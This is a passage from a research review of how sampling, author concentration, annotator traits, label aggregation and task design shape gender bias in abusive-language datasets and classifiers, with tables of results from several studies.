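### Two accounts behind most of the sexist tweets

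None of Waseem and Hovy's 17 search terms is about football, so a keyword search alone doesn't easily explain why the topic is so prominent. A better explanation may be who wrote the tweets. Two accounts, "Yes You're Sexist" and "Male Tears #4648", wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in Wiegand and colleagues' copy of the corpus, and the next account wrote only 50 tweets. Founta and colleagues say the corpus was collected through users as well as search terms, so the football tweets may have come in with one or both of these accounts.

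The names suggest accounts that exposed or mocked other people's sexism. If so, many of the "sexist" tweets may quote others' remarks, chosen by two account owners with particular interests.

When a few authors write most of one class, a classifier can learn their style and favourite subjects instead of abuse. Wiegand and colleagues note that two other teams reported good results from classifiers that used information about a tweet's author, but tested them only on this corpus. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, so such a classifier can identify nearly all of them just by recognising that account.

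This matters for Park and colleagues' explanation because author concentration and keyword sampling are separate faults. A researcher could search for the same 17 terms but keep at most ten tweets per account, which is close to a remedy Wiegand and colleagues propose. They also suggest adding random tweets that contain the skewed words, since most would be harmless. However, they warn that adding tweets for four football words would not fix this corpus.

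### Six corpora tested on one another

Wiegand and colleagues compared the two corpora with four others: Wikipedia comments from a Kaggle competition, Facebook comments collected by Kumar and colleagues, and two small corpora from mixed sources, one by Razavi and colleagues and one by Warner and Hirschberg. They merged all kinds of abuse into one class and trained the same type of classifier on each corpus.

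They also distinguished explicit abuse, which contains abusive words, from implicit abuse, which works by other means, such as stereotypes, jokes or sarcasm. One of their examples of implicit abuse is "i havent had an intelligent conversation with a woman". They counted an abusive text as explicit if it contained a word from a list of abusive words.

| Corpus | Texts | Sampling | Abusive | Explicit share of abuse | F1 |
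|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 312,737 | boosted random | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | 59,357 | boosted random | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | 1,525 | boosted random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | 3,438 | by topic | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem | 16,165 | by topic | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Kumar | 15,000 | by topic | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 |

"By topic" covers keyword searches and similar methods, such as collecting comments from Facebook pages on heated subjects. F1 is generally lower when a smaller share of the abuse is explicit, as one would expect if abusive words are easy to learn. Waseem and Hovy's corpus is the exception, since the classifier did well on it even though more than half of its abuse is implicit.

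Cross-corpus tests, which train a classifier on one corpus and test it on another, suggest why. Each row below is a training corpus and each column a test corpus. The figures in italics are for training and testing on the same corpus.

| | Kaggle | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | *88.2* | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta | 84.7 | *87.3* | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
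| Razavi | 72.2 | 73.3 | *83.3* | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | *71.8* | 61.8 | 52.9 |
| Waseem | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | *80.5* | 55.2 |
| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | *70.4* |

Classifiers trained on one boosted corpus and tested on another averaged 77, compared with 58 for topic-based corpora. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets fell from 80.5 on its own corpus to between 53 and 62 on others. Much of its apparent ability to detect implicit abuse therefore came from features specific to that corpus.

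Size doesn't explain this pattern. A classifier trained on Razavi and colleagues' 1,525 texts scored 73.3 on Founta and colleagues' tweets, while one trained on Waseem and Hovy's corpus, which is more than ten times as large, scored 60.9. Taking the training and test data from the same website doesn't seem to be enough either, because training on the Wikipedia comments gave much better results on Founta and colleagues' tweets than training on Waseem and Hovy's tweets did.

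However, the table can't show that sampling was responsible. The boosted corpora also have more explicit abuse and broad, similar labels, and either could help a classifier trained on one corpus work on another. A classifier trained to detect racism and sexism would do poorly on general insults even if both corpora were random samples.

### Both methods applied to the same comments

Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, removed some of these differences by applying both methods to each of two sources, the Kaggle Wikipedia comments and the news-site comments in Civil Comments. From each source, they drew three random samples of 20,000 comments and three samples of 20,000 comments containing topic words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". The Wikipedia source was already boosted, and they assumed the news comments were similar, so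 they used the random samples to represent boosted random sampling.

They trained and tested a classifier on each sample and averaged the results:

| Source | Sample | Abusive | F1, abusive class | F1, harmless class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | random | 9.5% | 65.6 | 97.1 |
| Wikipedia | topic words | 6.2% | 52.0 | 97.7 |
| News sites | random | 8.1% | 33.7 | 96.2 |
| News sites | topic words | 9.3% | 28.9 | 95.6 |

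Razo and Kübler put the difference between the methods at about 1%, compared with up to 18 points between Wiegand and colleagues' corpora. The 1% fits the difference in overall accuracy, but more than 90% of the comments are harmless, so accuracy hardly reflects how well a classifier finds abuse. Wiegand and colleagues' 18 points are in F1 averaged over both classes. By that measure, Razo and Kübler's methods differ by 6.6 points on Wikipedia and 2.7 on the news comments. These differences are still smaller than 18 points, but not by as much as the 1% would imply.

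The source of the text affected F1 for the abusive class more than the collection method did. With random sampling, F1 was 32 points lower on the news comments than on Wikipedia. Switching to topic words lowered it by 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on the news comments.

Razo and Kübler also tested a single topic by sampling only news comments that mentioned "Trump". F1 for the abusive class rose to 38.9, ten points higher than on the sample with many topics. This may help explain Waseem and Hovy's high score, since abuse about one subject probably repeats the same words. But 13.6% of the "Trump" comments were abusive, so the classifier also had more abuse to learn from.

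The experiment casts doubt on the link between boosted sampling and explicit abuse. Razo and Kübler found that Wiegand and colleagues' word list was far too broad, because it matched 77% of the harmless comments in their random Wikipedia sample. They made a stricter list of 151 words by having three native speakers check a shorter version of the original. With this list, 64% of the abuse in the random Wikipedia sample was explicit, compared with 65% in the topic sample. In the news comments, 39% of the abuse in the topic sample was explicit, compared with 32% in the random sample.

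But Razo and Kübler did not repeat the tests that had revealed the worst problems. They tested each classifier on comments from its own sample, where a learned link between "football" and abuse helps the score. They left for later work the test of training on one kind of sample and testing on the other. Their topic words also covered many subjects, whereas Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets came mostly from two accounts. The experiment is good evidence that topic sampling doesn't always change in-corpus scores by much, but we can learn little from it about the false alarms such a classifier would raise elsewhere.

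### What this implies for gender words

Both studies measured how well classifiers detect abuse, but neither compared the classifiers' errors on women and men. Wiegand and colleagues' top ten words for Waseem and Hovy's corpus include "mankind" but no form of "woman" or "man".

Still, the same process can affect words for groups of people. In Warner and Hirschberg's corpus, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were abusive. Only 14.3% of the corpus was abusive, so the word was about 24 times as frequent in abusive texts as in harmless ones.

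*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a newer corpus, gives more direct evidence on talk about gender. It contains 9,600 comments from YouTube channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria. For each country, there are 1,500 comments found with a list of gender-related keywords, 1,500 drawn purely at random, and 200 that contain none of the keywords. Local labellers first decided whether a comment referred to gender, and then whether it did so negatively, positively or neutrally.

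About three in ten random comments referred to gender. Among those where the labellers agreed on the attitude, 18% were negative, 67% neutral and 16% positive. In the rest of the corpus, nearly all of it from the keyword search, about 58% were negative, judging by the published totals. Both parts had the same platform, labellers and definitions, so the search must have caused nearly all of this difference.

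The effect may be larger here than in other corpora because the keywords included gendered slurs, and Koch and colleagues took up to 20 comments for each keyword, which gives rare slurs as much weight as common words. They also combined references to women and men. A keyword search would produce a gap between the genders only if it linked female words to abuse more strongly than male ones. That seems likely for Waseem and Hovy's terms about feminism, but it is untested.

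Topic bias and gender bias could also partly replace each other. If "commentator" and "football" already identify many sexist tweets, a network may rely less on "woman". Deleting the football words might therefore make a classifier better on sports tweets and worse on "You are a good woman". FPED would reflect only the decline, because it is computed on template sentences, which contain no topic words.

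### The keywords inside the abusive-tweet corpus

The abusive-tweet corpus was also selected partly by keyword. An estimated three-fifths of its abuse comes from the boosted tweets, which all had to contain an offensive word.

Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, searched the 100,000-tweet release for slurs and swear words, using the same two dictionaries that Founta and colleagues had used for boosting. Combining the labels as Park and colleagues did gives:

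| | Abusive or hateful | Normal or spam |
|---|---|---|
| with a slur or swear word | 26,428 | 5,517 |
| without one | 5,687 | 62,364 |

A program that flagged every tweet with a word from the dictionaries would catch 82% of the abuse, and 83% of the tweets it flagged would be abusive. It would classify 89% of the corpus correctly. That share is probably lower in the 60,000 tweets that Park and colleagues used, because the larger release seems to contain many more boosted tweets.

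Slurs and swear words are much more strongly linked to the labels in Founta and colleagues' corpus than in two other Twitter corpora that Yin and Zubiaga examined. Cramér's V, which measures the strength of this link from 0 to 1, is 0.76 for Founta and colleagues' corpus, 0.36 for AbuseEval and 0.16 for Davidson and colleagues' corpus of hateful and offensive tweets (calculated from Yin and Zubiaga's published statistics). The last figure is low because 99% of the tweets in that corpus contain a slur or swear word, so the presence of one barely helps to distinguish between labels.

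This suggests another reason for the small gender bias that Park and colleagues measured. A program that only looked up offensive adjectives would have an FPED and FNED of zero on their templates, because both sentences in a pair contain the same adjective, but it would miss every sexist remark without an offensive word. A neural network that had learned something similar would also look unbiased.

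Yin and Zubiaga found that networks rely partly on slurs and swear words to detect abuse. When they trained BERT on each of the three corpora, it usually classified abuse without such words as harmless. The version trained on Founta and colleagues' corpus also flagged harmless swearing as abuse more often than the other two.

There is some evidence that such classifiers miss hatred of women in particular. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, tested ToxDect, a classifier trained on original and automatically relabelled tweets from Founta and colleagues' corpus. The language model GPT-3.5 wrote the test texts. ToxDect caught 25% of the hateful texts about women, compared with 96% of those about Black people and 97% of those about Muslims.

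The other classifiers in the test caught more, from 59% for HateBERT to 83% for the larger version of Llama Guard 3. But all of them gave lower scores to sentences about women than to the same sentences about most other groups, so the weakness is not limited to one corpus. ToxDect did worst on women, trans people, disabled people and immigrants, and Jin and colleagues suspect that its training data represents these four groups poorly.

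In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) found a milder version of the problem in a BERT classifier trained on the same corpus to separate hateful texts from all others. It was right on 91% of explicit statements, such as "I hate" followed by a group, but on only 61% of implicit ones, such as the statement that a group belongs in a zoo. It was right on 52% of all the test cases about women.

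However, that classifier correctly classified every harmless sentence with a swear word as not hateful, perhaps because Founta and colleagues' labellers had marked most swearing "abusive" rather than "hateful". Park and colleagues merged those two labels, which makes profanity much more useful for predicting the combined label.

Classifiers still confuse profanity with hate in later evaluations. Tonneau and colleagues looked at the 0.5% of tweets that the best supervised classifier in each language scored as most hateful. On average, 38% of these were offensive but did not attack a protected group. They also tested GPT-5.1, which detected most of the hate but flagged far too many harmless tweets.

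Koch and colleagues found the opposite error with a ready-made toxicity classifier. It flagged only 7% of the randomly sampled comments that referred to gender. Even if every comment it flagged was hostile, it must have missed more than half of the hostile comments about gender.

### How researchers collect tweets now

Keyword search is still the most common method. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and similar content, 70 of them from Twitter:

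| Method of selection | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Searching for keywords or hashtags | 73 |
| Collecting comments on chosen pages or replies to chosen accounts | 26 |
| Collecting posts by chosen users | 25 |
| Using scores from an existing classifier | 7 |

Of the 135 datasets, 47 combine several methods. The 25 that start from chosen users may, like Waseem and Hovy's corpus, contain a large share of posts from a few people, unless their creators limit the number of posts per person.

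Several alternatives are meant to weaken the link between words and labels. Yin and Zubiaga recommend search terms that are not offensive in themselves, such as "you are" and "she is", which were used to build one earlier corpus. These should retrieve more harmless tweets than slurs do. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) borrows a method called pooling from research on search engines. Several systems each rank the tweets, and people label the ones near the top of any ranking, so the selection depends less on one list of words.

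Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, combine random sampling with classifier scores. They started with 29 million Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022 and used an existing classifier to estimate how likely each one was to be hateful. For each year they then selected:

- 500 tweets at random
- 500 tweets spread evenly over the scores, with 50 from each tenth of the range between 0 and 1

Three people labelled each of the 10,000 tweets without relying on the scores, and 31% were hateful. That share is about as high as in Waseem and Hovy's corpus, even though these tweets were collected without a list of search terms.

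The method has an advantage for gender words that boosting with offensive words lacks. If the first classifier wrongly gives high scores to harmless tweets about women, some of those tweets will enter the corpus, and the labellers will mark them as harmless. A new classifier can then learn from examples of the error it should avoid. Hateful tweets that the first classifier misses are harder to collect, because they are mixed in with many harmless tweets that also have low scores.

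Bokaei and colleagues do not report how often gender words appear in hateful and harmless tweets. But half of the corpus was sampled at random, so a researcher could calculate how often tweets containing "woman" and tweets containing "man" are abusive in each half, and see how much selection by score changed those rates.

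## Who labels the tweets, and by what definition

Labels can create or hide gender bias even when the tweets in a corpus stay the same.

Take 200 invented tweets, half of them containing "woman" and half "man":

| Type of tweet | "woman" | "man" |
|---|---|---|
| crude insult | 30 | 30 |
| polite stereotype | 30 | 5 |
| mild teasing | 15 | 15 |
| other harmless talk | 25 | 50 |

Three people label the tweets by different rules. The last column shows how much the word-count model's odds of abuse rise when "woman" replaces "man".

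| The labeller flags | "woman" | "man" | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| crude insults | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| sexism (insults to women and all stereotypes) | 60 | 5 | 28.5 |
| crude insults, plus teasing of women | 45 | 30 | 1.9 |

Only the third labeller holds women and men to different standards of rudeness, but the second rule skews the labels for the word "woman" far more. The first rule creates no gap, but it trains a classifier to treat 30 stereotypes about women as harmless. Park and colleagues' templates contain no stereotypes, so FPED and FNED computed on them would not reveal this fault.

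### Tests for sexism and definitions of abuse

The sexist-tweet corpus resembles the second labeller's work. Six of Waseem and Hovy's eleven tests concern what a tweet does to a "minority", such as attacking one or criticising one without a well-founded argument. When labelling for sexism, they counted women as a minority. A rude remark about a contestant's cooking may therefore count as an attack on a minority if the contestant is a woman, but it meets none of the tests if the contestant is a man.

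Founta and colleagues told the workers labelling the abusive-tweet corpus that abusive language is strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language "using profanity" that debases someone or something or shows intense emotion. A tweet can meet this definition without targeting a person, for instance by swearing at a late bus. Their definition of hate speech includes hatred based on gender, but it applies equally to women and men.

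Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine people who label text on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most put the instructions ahead of their own views, partly because clients can refuse to pay for work they dislike. When a task gave little guidance, some relied on their own idea of hate speech or on habits from earlier tasks. One had learned to expect "true hate speech" to call for violence, or at least to go beyond being politically incorrect.

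Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, argue that sexism and offence are different things and need separate labels. (Talat published the 2016 papers on the sexist-tweet corpus under the name Waseem.) In their view, a statement is sexist if it contains a stereotype that exists in the culture, whether or not a given reader minds it, while offence depends on the reader. Park and colleagues merged "abusive" and "hateful" into one class, the opposite of what *Subjective Isms?* recommends.

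One of the paper's examples, "women need to be protected", sounds kind but implies weakness. Waseem and Hovy's test covers only negative stereotypes, and Founta and colleagues' definition of abuse requires profanity, so annotators using either could leave this claim unflagged. Labelling it as sexist would make a corpus more accurate, but it could also teach a classifier that friendly words next to "women" indicate sexism. The corpus would also need plenty of ordinary praise of women to avoid more errors like the one on "You are a good woman".

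### Activists and crowd workers on the same tweets

In Waseem's extension of the corpus, crowd workers and activists labelled the same 6,909 tweets. By majority vote, the crowd workers labelled more tweets as sexist than the activists did (19.0% against 13.1%) and more as racist (5.8% against 1.4%).

Waseem measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of tweets on which two labellers agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

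Kappa between the activists and the crowd majority was 0.34. With the published label shares, chance would produce agreement on about 63% of the tweets, so the two groups must have agreed on roughly 76%. Kappa rose to 0.70 on tweets where the crowd was unanimous, so Waseem suggests that experts concentrate on the tweets that divide the crowd. But unanimous tweets are probably also the easiest, so the higher figure doesn't mean that crowd workers are reliable on subtle sexism.

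The comparison does not isolate expertise completely. Waseem does not say whether the crowd workers also received the eleven tests, and only the activists could skip tweets.

Waseem concludes that the activists' labels produce better classifiers. With the same text-based features, F1 was 91.2 on their labels and 86.4 on the crowd's. But a classifier that labels every tweet "neither" would score 77.8 on the activists' labels and 70.8 on the crowd's. The activists' baseline is higher because they flagged fewer tweets, and the gain over the baseline is larger with the crowd's labels. Waseem did not measure errors by gender, but a researcher could do so by training one classifier on each set of labels and running both on the templates.

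### Disputed labels in the original corpus

On the 2,876 tweets that the extension shares with the original corpus, the new labels agreed poorly with Waseem and Hovy's, with an average kappa of only 0.14. Even so, the two groups must have agreed on more than 90% of the tweets, because Waseem and Hovy had marked just 96 as hateful (95 of them sexist), and in the vast majority of disagreements they had found hate speech where the new labellers had not. If the new labellers had confirmed 9 of the 96 and flagged 10 others, for example, the groups would have agreed on nearly 97% of the tweets, with a kappa of about 0.15.

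The low kappa suggests that the new labellers rejected most of the original "sexist" labels in this sample. It is weaker evidence about the whole corpus, where 20% of the tweets are sexist, compared with 3% in the sample.

Waseem and Hovy report a much higher kappa of 0.84 with their outside reviewer, but she was checking existing labels, which tend to influence reviewers' judgments. Sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements, and 98% of her changes were to "neither".

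One disputed tweet reads "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR". The authors labelled it sexist, but the reviewer saw no sexism in it without more context. In another, a viewer tells a contestant called Kat that she is not the only one who has fought hard. The authors thought this singled out a woman, but the reviewer thought it was about effort.

Neither tweet contains a gender word, so their labels don't change the share of tweets containing "woman" that are labelled abusive. The authors' broad standard would teach a classifier that the contestants' names and the programme's hashtag indicate sexism. "Kat" is the fifth most frequent word in their sexist tweets. A broad definition of sexism therefore adds to the bias on the templates only if the extra tweets it catches contain female words.

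### The crowd behind the abusive-tweet corpus

Founta and colleagues asked their workers for some personal details. In the preprint, 67.5% are men and 44.8% come from Venezuela, followed by the United States with 7.9%. In the published paper, which uses the smaller corpus, 66.6% are men and 48% are Venezuelan.

Given these figures, men would outnumber women on about 80% of the five-person panels if every worker labelled the same number of tweets and the website distributed the tweets at random. This would affect the labels only if men and women judged tweets differently, and Founta and colleagues do not compare the two groups' judgments.

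The Venezuelan share suggests that many workers were reading English as a second language. They may have found swear words easier to recognise than sarcasm or politely worded stereotypes. This would fit the close link between profanity and the labels in this corpus, but the definition of "abusive" and the boosted sampling could produce the same link even if the workers were native speakers.

### Gender and attitudes of the labellers

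Studies of sexist content do not show a consistent difference between male and female labellers. Hettiachchi and colleagues had 109 American crowd workers label 140 tweets directed at seven public figures. Experts considered 50 of the tweets hateful towards women. In the first phase, workers chose between "hate speech" and "not hate speech". Women chose "hate speech" for 42.4% of the tweets they labelled and men for 31.4%, a significant difference. In the second phase, when workers also had to choose a type of hate speech, the difference was no longer significant.

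Women flagged more tweets as hate speech than men did, but this did not bring their labels closer to the experts'. In the first phase, women matched the experts' labels 63% of the time and men 65%. A worker who answered "not hate speech" every time would have matched them about as often.

Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, found the opposite tendency. They had 43 British crowd workers relabel 1,600 posts from two existing corpora of sexism and misogyny. Men were somewhat more likely than women to label a post sexist, but the difference was not significant after a correction for testing several factors.

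Attitudes predicted labels better than gender did, though not always in the expected way:

- In Jiang and colleagues' study, workers who scored high on accepting hierarchies between groups, or on hostility to feminism, labelled fewer posts sexist. Those who scored high on authoritarianism labelled more, although the effect was not significant among those with the very highest scores.
- In Hettiachchi and colleagues' study, workers with more "benevolent" sexism, the belief that women are delicate and need men's protection, tagged more tweets as hateful and agreed less with the experts. Left-leaning workers tagged fewer tweets than right-leaning ones and agreed with the experts more.

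Labellers who feel protective of women could flag harmless remarks about them as sexist, which would raise the share of tweets containing "woman" that are labelled abusive. A high rate of "sexist" labels therefore does not show that the labellers are feminists.

A similar effect appears with race. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found that labellers with stronger racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A classifier trained on their labels can therefore miss abuse of Black people and wrongly flag harmless posts in African American English.

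Jiang and colleagues' results also show how much labels can change when the posts and the guidelines stay the same. Under the original labels, 346 of the 1,600 posts were sexist or misogynistic, while the new workers, by majority vote, marked 503 that way. Agreement among the new workers was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of labellers, was 0.02). Some of this disagreement must be difference of opinion, but agreement this low may also mean that some workers answered carelessly.

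### Training on men's or women's labels

Excell and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection*, tested whether the labellers' gender changes a classifier. They used the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had also used, where women made 34% of the judgments. They trained one BERT classifier on men's labels and one on women's, and measured the share of toxic comments that each recognised:

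| Training labels | Tested on men's labels | Tested on women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| men's | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| women's | 85.3% | 79.9% |

Training on women's labels helped a little on both tests, but the choice of test labels made a bigger difference. Excell and Al Moubayed think this may be because the women agreed less with one another. The researchers did not report false-alarm rates, so the classifier trained on women's labels may simply have flagged more comments. They also use "gender bias" to mean that one gender's opinions dominate a classifier's output, which is separate from a gap in errors between "woman" and "man".

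Binns, Veale and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the same corpus in *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017). Their classifiers recognised 42 to 43% of the comments that women had labelled toxic and 46 to 47% of those that men had labelled toxic, whether the training labels came from women or men.

The two papers contradict each other on whether women or men found the comments more toxic. Both report slightly lower average scores from women. Binns and colleagues take this to mean that women found the comments less toxic, while Excell and Al Moubayed take it to mean that women found them more toxic. The corpus uses a scale from −2 for "very toxic" to 2 for "very healthy", so Excell and Al Moubayed are right unless Binns and colleagues reversed the scale. Excell and Al Moubayed also found that women labelled 1.7% more comments as toxic.

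### What a majority vote removes

Majority voting removes careless errors, but it also removes judgments that only a minority of people make. Suppose 30% of workers would flag a politely worded stereotype as abusive and 90% would flag a crude insult. A majority of five random workers would then have a 16% chance of flagging the stereotype and a 99% chance of flagging the insult. The vote makes the stereotype look more harmless, and the insult more clearly abusive, than the workers' individual opinions do.

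Such disputes were common in the abusive-tweet corpus. For 44% of the tweets in the published version, at least two of the five workers disagreed with the winning label.

Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, used two corpora of sexism to compare the majority label with the label that the fewest people chose. In the first corpus, which has five labels per post, everyone agreed on 66% of the posts. Under the majority rule, 31.5% of the posts were labelled sexist, compared with 34.3% under the minority rule. These figures imply that about half of the posts that most people labelled sexist had at least one dissenter, compared with about a quarter of the others.

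Classifiers trained on the two sets of labels differed much more than the labels did. BERT flagged 31.5% of posts after training on majority labels and 43.4% after training on minority labels. For RoBERTa, the figures were 28.3% and 48.6%. Pandya and colleagues take this as a sign that models amplify differences in labels. But using minority labels reverses every disputed label, including correct ones, and BERT's F1 fell from 82.6 to 68.7, so some of the extra flags may come from noisy training data.

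The second corpus sorts sexist posts into 11 types. Five of these, including dehumanisation, backhanded compliments and condescending advice, made up 26% of the labels under the minority rule but 11% under the majority rule and 12% when an expert settled disputes. The minority rule favours rarely chosen labels by design, so the 26% is not an estimate of the true share. Still, an expert judged 69% of a sample of disputes in the first corpus, and 76% in the second, to be reasonable differences of opinion rather than mistakes.

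A majority vote can therefore label disputed stereotypes about women as harmless in the training data. A smaller share of the tweets containing "woman" would then be labelled abusive. A classifier trained on them would raise fewer false alarms about women and get a better FPED, but it would also miss more sexism. Voting may have had this effect in the abusive-tweet corpus, though it doesn't always reduce the number of positive labels, as Waseem's comparison with the activists shows.

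### The layout of the labelling task

How the questions are arranged on screen also changes the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 crowd workers labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Each worker saw one of five randomly assigned layouts, and each tweet received three labels per layout.

| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
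| both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| for each tweet, hate speech first, then offence | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| for each tweet, offence first, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| all tweets for hate speech, then all for offence | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| all tweets for offence, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of either kind, perhaps because workers who had found one problem did not look for a second. When workers went through all their tweets twice, they gave fewer "offensive" labels if that question came second. Kern and colleagues suggest they were tired by then.

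BERT classifiers trained on the five sets of labels also performed differently. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of offensive and other tweets classified correctly) ranged from 77.2% with the single-screen labels to 80.2%. The classifiers did not do best on test labels from their own layout, so they had not simply learned patterns specific to it. Kern and colleagues did not study gender words, and a layout that adds flags equally to tweets about women and men would not widen the gap between them.

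The number of answers on offer may matter even more than their order. The published counts from Hettiachchi and colleagues' two phases give these rates:

| Experts' label | Workers chose hate speech, two options | Workers chose any type of hate speech, six options |
|---|---|---|
| hateful | 50% | 75% |
| not hateful | 28% | 50% |

Workers flagged far more tweets of every kind when they could choose from five types of hate speech and a single "no" option. This six-option phase always came second, and each worker saw new tweets in it, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the rise. All the tweets were aimed at particular people, and the labels were about hatred of women. In a mixed corpus, these options would add flags mainly to tweets about women.

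### Language models as labellers

A language model can replace crowd workers, but its labels still depend on the wording of the task. Jiang and colleagues had Flan-T5, an older open model, predict individual workers' labels. Average F1 over the two classes was 65.3 when the prompt used the word "sexist", 61.1 with "misogynistic" and 60.3 with "GBV" (gender-based violence). Adding a short description of the worker's background and attitudes raised the score for "misogynistic" to 64.7 but barely changed the one for "sexist". Giving the model all the worker's questionnaire answers lowered both scores.

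Pandya and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge whether disputed labels were reasonable, and its judgments matched their expert's 87% of the time. They asked it whether the minority's label was valid and, if so, why, which may have biased it toward answering yes.

Newer models can add their own gender skew. In Wang and Song's 2026 tests, two of four language models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups. If used to label a corpus, either of those two models would probably mark too many hostile tweets about women as harmless. A classifier trained on those labels could look fair on template tests for the same reason as one trained on majority votes, and it would miss the same kind of sexism.

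The error would also be harder to notice than one in a crowd's labels. When five people label a tweet, a split vote shows that they disagree about it. Five answers from one model may all contain the same mistake, so to find it, a developer would need people to label a sample of the tweets about women and men.

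## Gender bias in comparisons of other corpora

Most other corpora of sexism and abuse do not include a test that compares women with men, but several still show how labels, sampling or size affect what a classifier learns about gender words.

### Sexism defined by psychological scales

*Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2020) bases its definition of sexism on questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexist attitudes. It derives four categories of sexist content from them: expectations about how women should behave, stereotypes, endorsement of inequality, and denial that inequality exists. A tweet could also count as sexist for its phrasing, but only if it insulted someone because of their sex.

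Crowd workers who had passed a test on this definition then judged samples of existing tweets, with five workers per tweet. Most workers found only 278 (41%) of 678 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled sexist to be sexist, along with 8 of 678 they had labelled harmless. At these rates, relabelling the original corpus would cut its share of sexist tweets from about 23% to 10%. The corpus's class balance therefore depends partly on how Waseem and Hovy defined sexism.

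The new labels also changed what words indicate. The crowd workers judged many attacks on Kat, the cooking-show contestant, to be rude but not sexist, including one from someone who hoped a bus would hit her. A word-based classifier trained on the new labels treated her name as evidence that a tweet is *not* sexist.

"Girl" remained strong evidence of sexism, with a weight of 2.94, but so did "man", with 2.05. The weights are only roughly comparable because the method counts rarer words more heavily. They suggest that a sexism classifier can treat any mention of gender as evidence of sexism, and that the difference between the genders is smaller than this shared effect.

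Samory and colleagues also tested a rule that flags every tweet containing a word that is gendered by definition, such as "mother" or "waitress". It reached an average F1 of 73 on a mixture of Waseem and Hovy's tweets and a set of benevolently sexist tweets, with the original labels. If the word list covers both genders equally, the rule has an FPED of zero, even though it flags nearly all conversation about gender.

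The paper adds its own corpus of tweets, collected by searching for the phrase "call me sexist, but". The workers labelled 60% of 1,280 sampled tweets as sexist. They did not see the phrase, because a pilot had shown that it made people more likely to call the rest of the tweet sexist.

### Misogyny corpora with nearly equal classes

The corpora of the Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI) competitions offer a test of whether equal classes prevent bias. In *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019) trained a classifier on 4,000 English tweets from the 2018 competition, 45% of which crowd workers had labelled misogynous. The classifier used a pretrained network to turn each tweet into a vector, and they averaged the results of ten training runs.

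The test used 1,464 template sentences containing twelve words for women. The false positive equality difference (FPED) was 17.49 and the false negative equality difference (FNED) was 20.64. With twelve words, neither can exceed 6 in a single run, so the numbers are either totals over the ten runs or percentages. The false positive rate for a typical word differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points if they are totals, but by only 1.5 points if they are percentages.

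Neither number measures a gap between women and men, because the templates contain no words for men.

Unlike Park and colleagues' templates, these templates match the classifier's task, since both concern misogyny. The classifier's AUC was only 0.634 on the templates, but it was also low on held-out tweets, at 0.717. This drop was much smaller than the one Park and colleagues saw on the sexist tweets.

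Some template labels are debatable. Nozza and colleagues label the statement that women "should be protected" as harmless, although it would count as benevolent sexism under one of the questionnaires that Samory and colleagues' definition draws on.

The researchers also tested the effect of composition by adding harmless tweets from Waseem and Hovy to the corpus. Adding a random selection of these tweets lowered FPED to 11.44, and adding tweets that balanced the skewed words lowered it to 9.61. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, random additions did not help. One likely reason for the difference is that Waseem and Hovy had searched for arguments about women, so even a random selection of their harmless tweets contains many female words.

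*AMI @ EVALITA2020* (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2020) describes the 2020 competition, which used Italian tweets. The training set had 5,000 tweets, 47% of them misogynous. One task combined the AUC on real tweets with the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs on template sentences. A simple word-based baseline scored 0.602 and the best entry scored 0.882. The organisers had also supplied about 2,000 template sentences for training, so a high score may partly reflect training on similar sentences.

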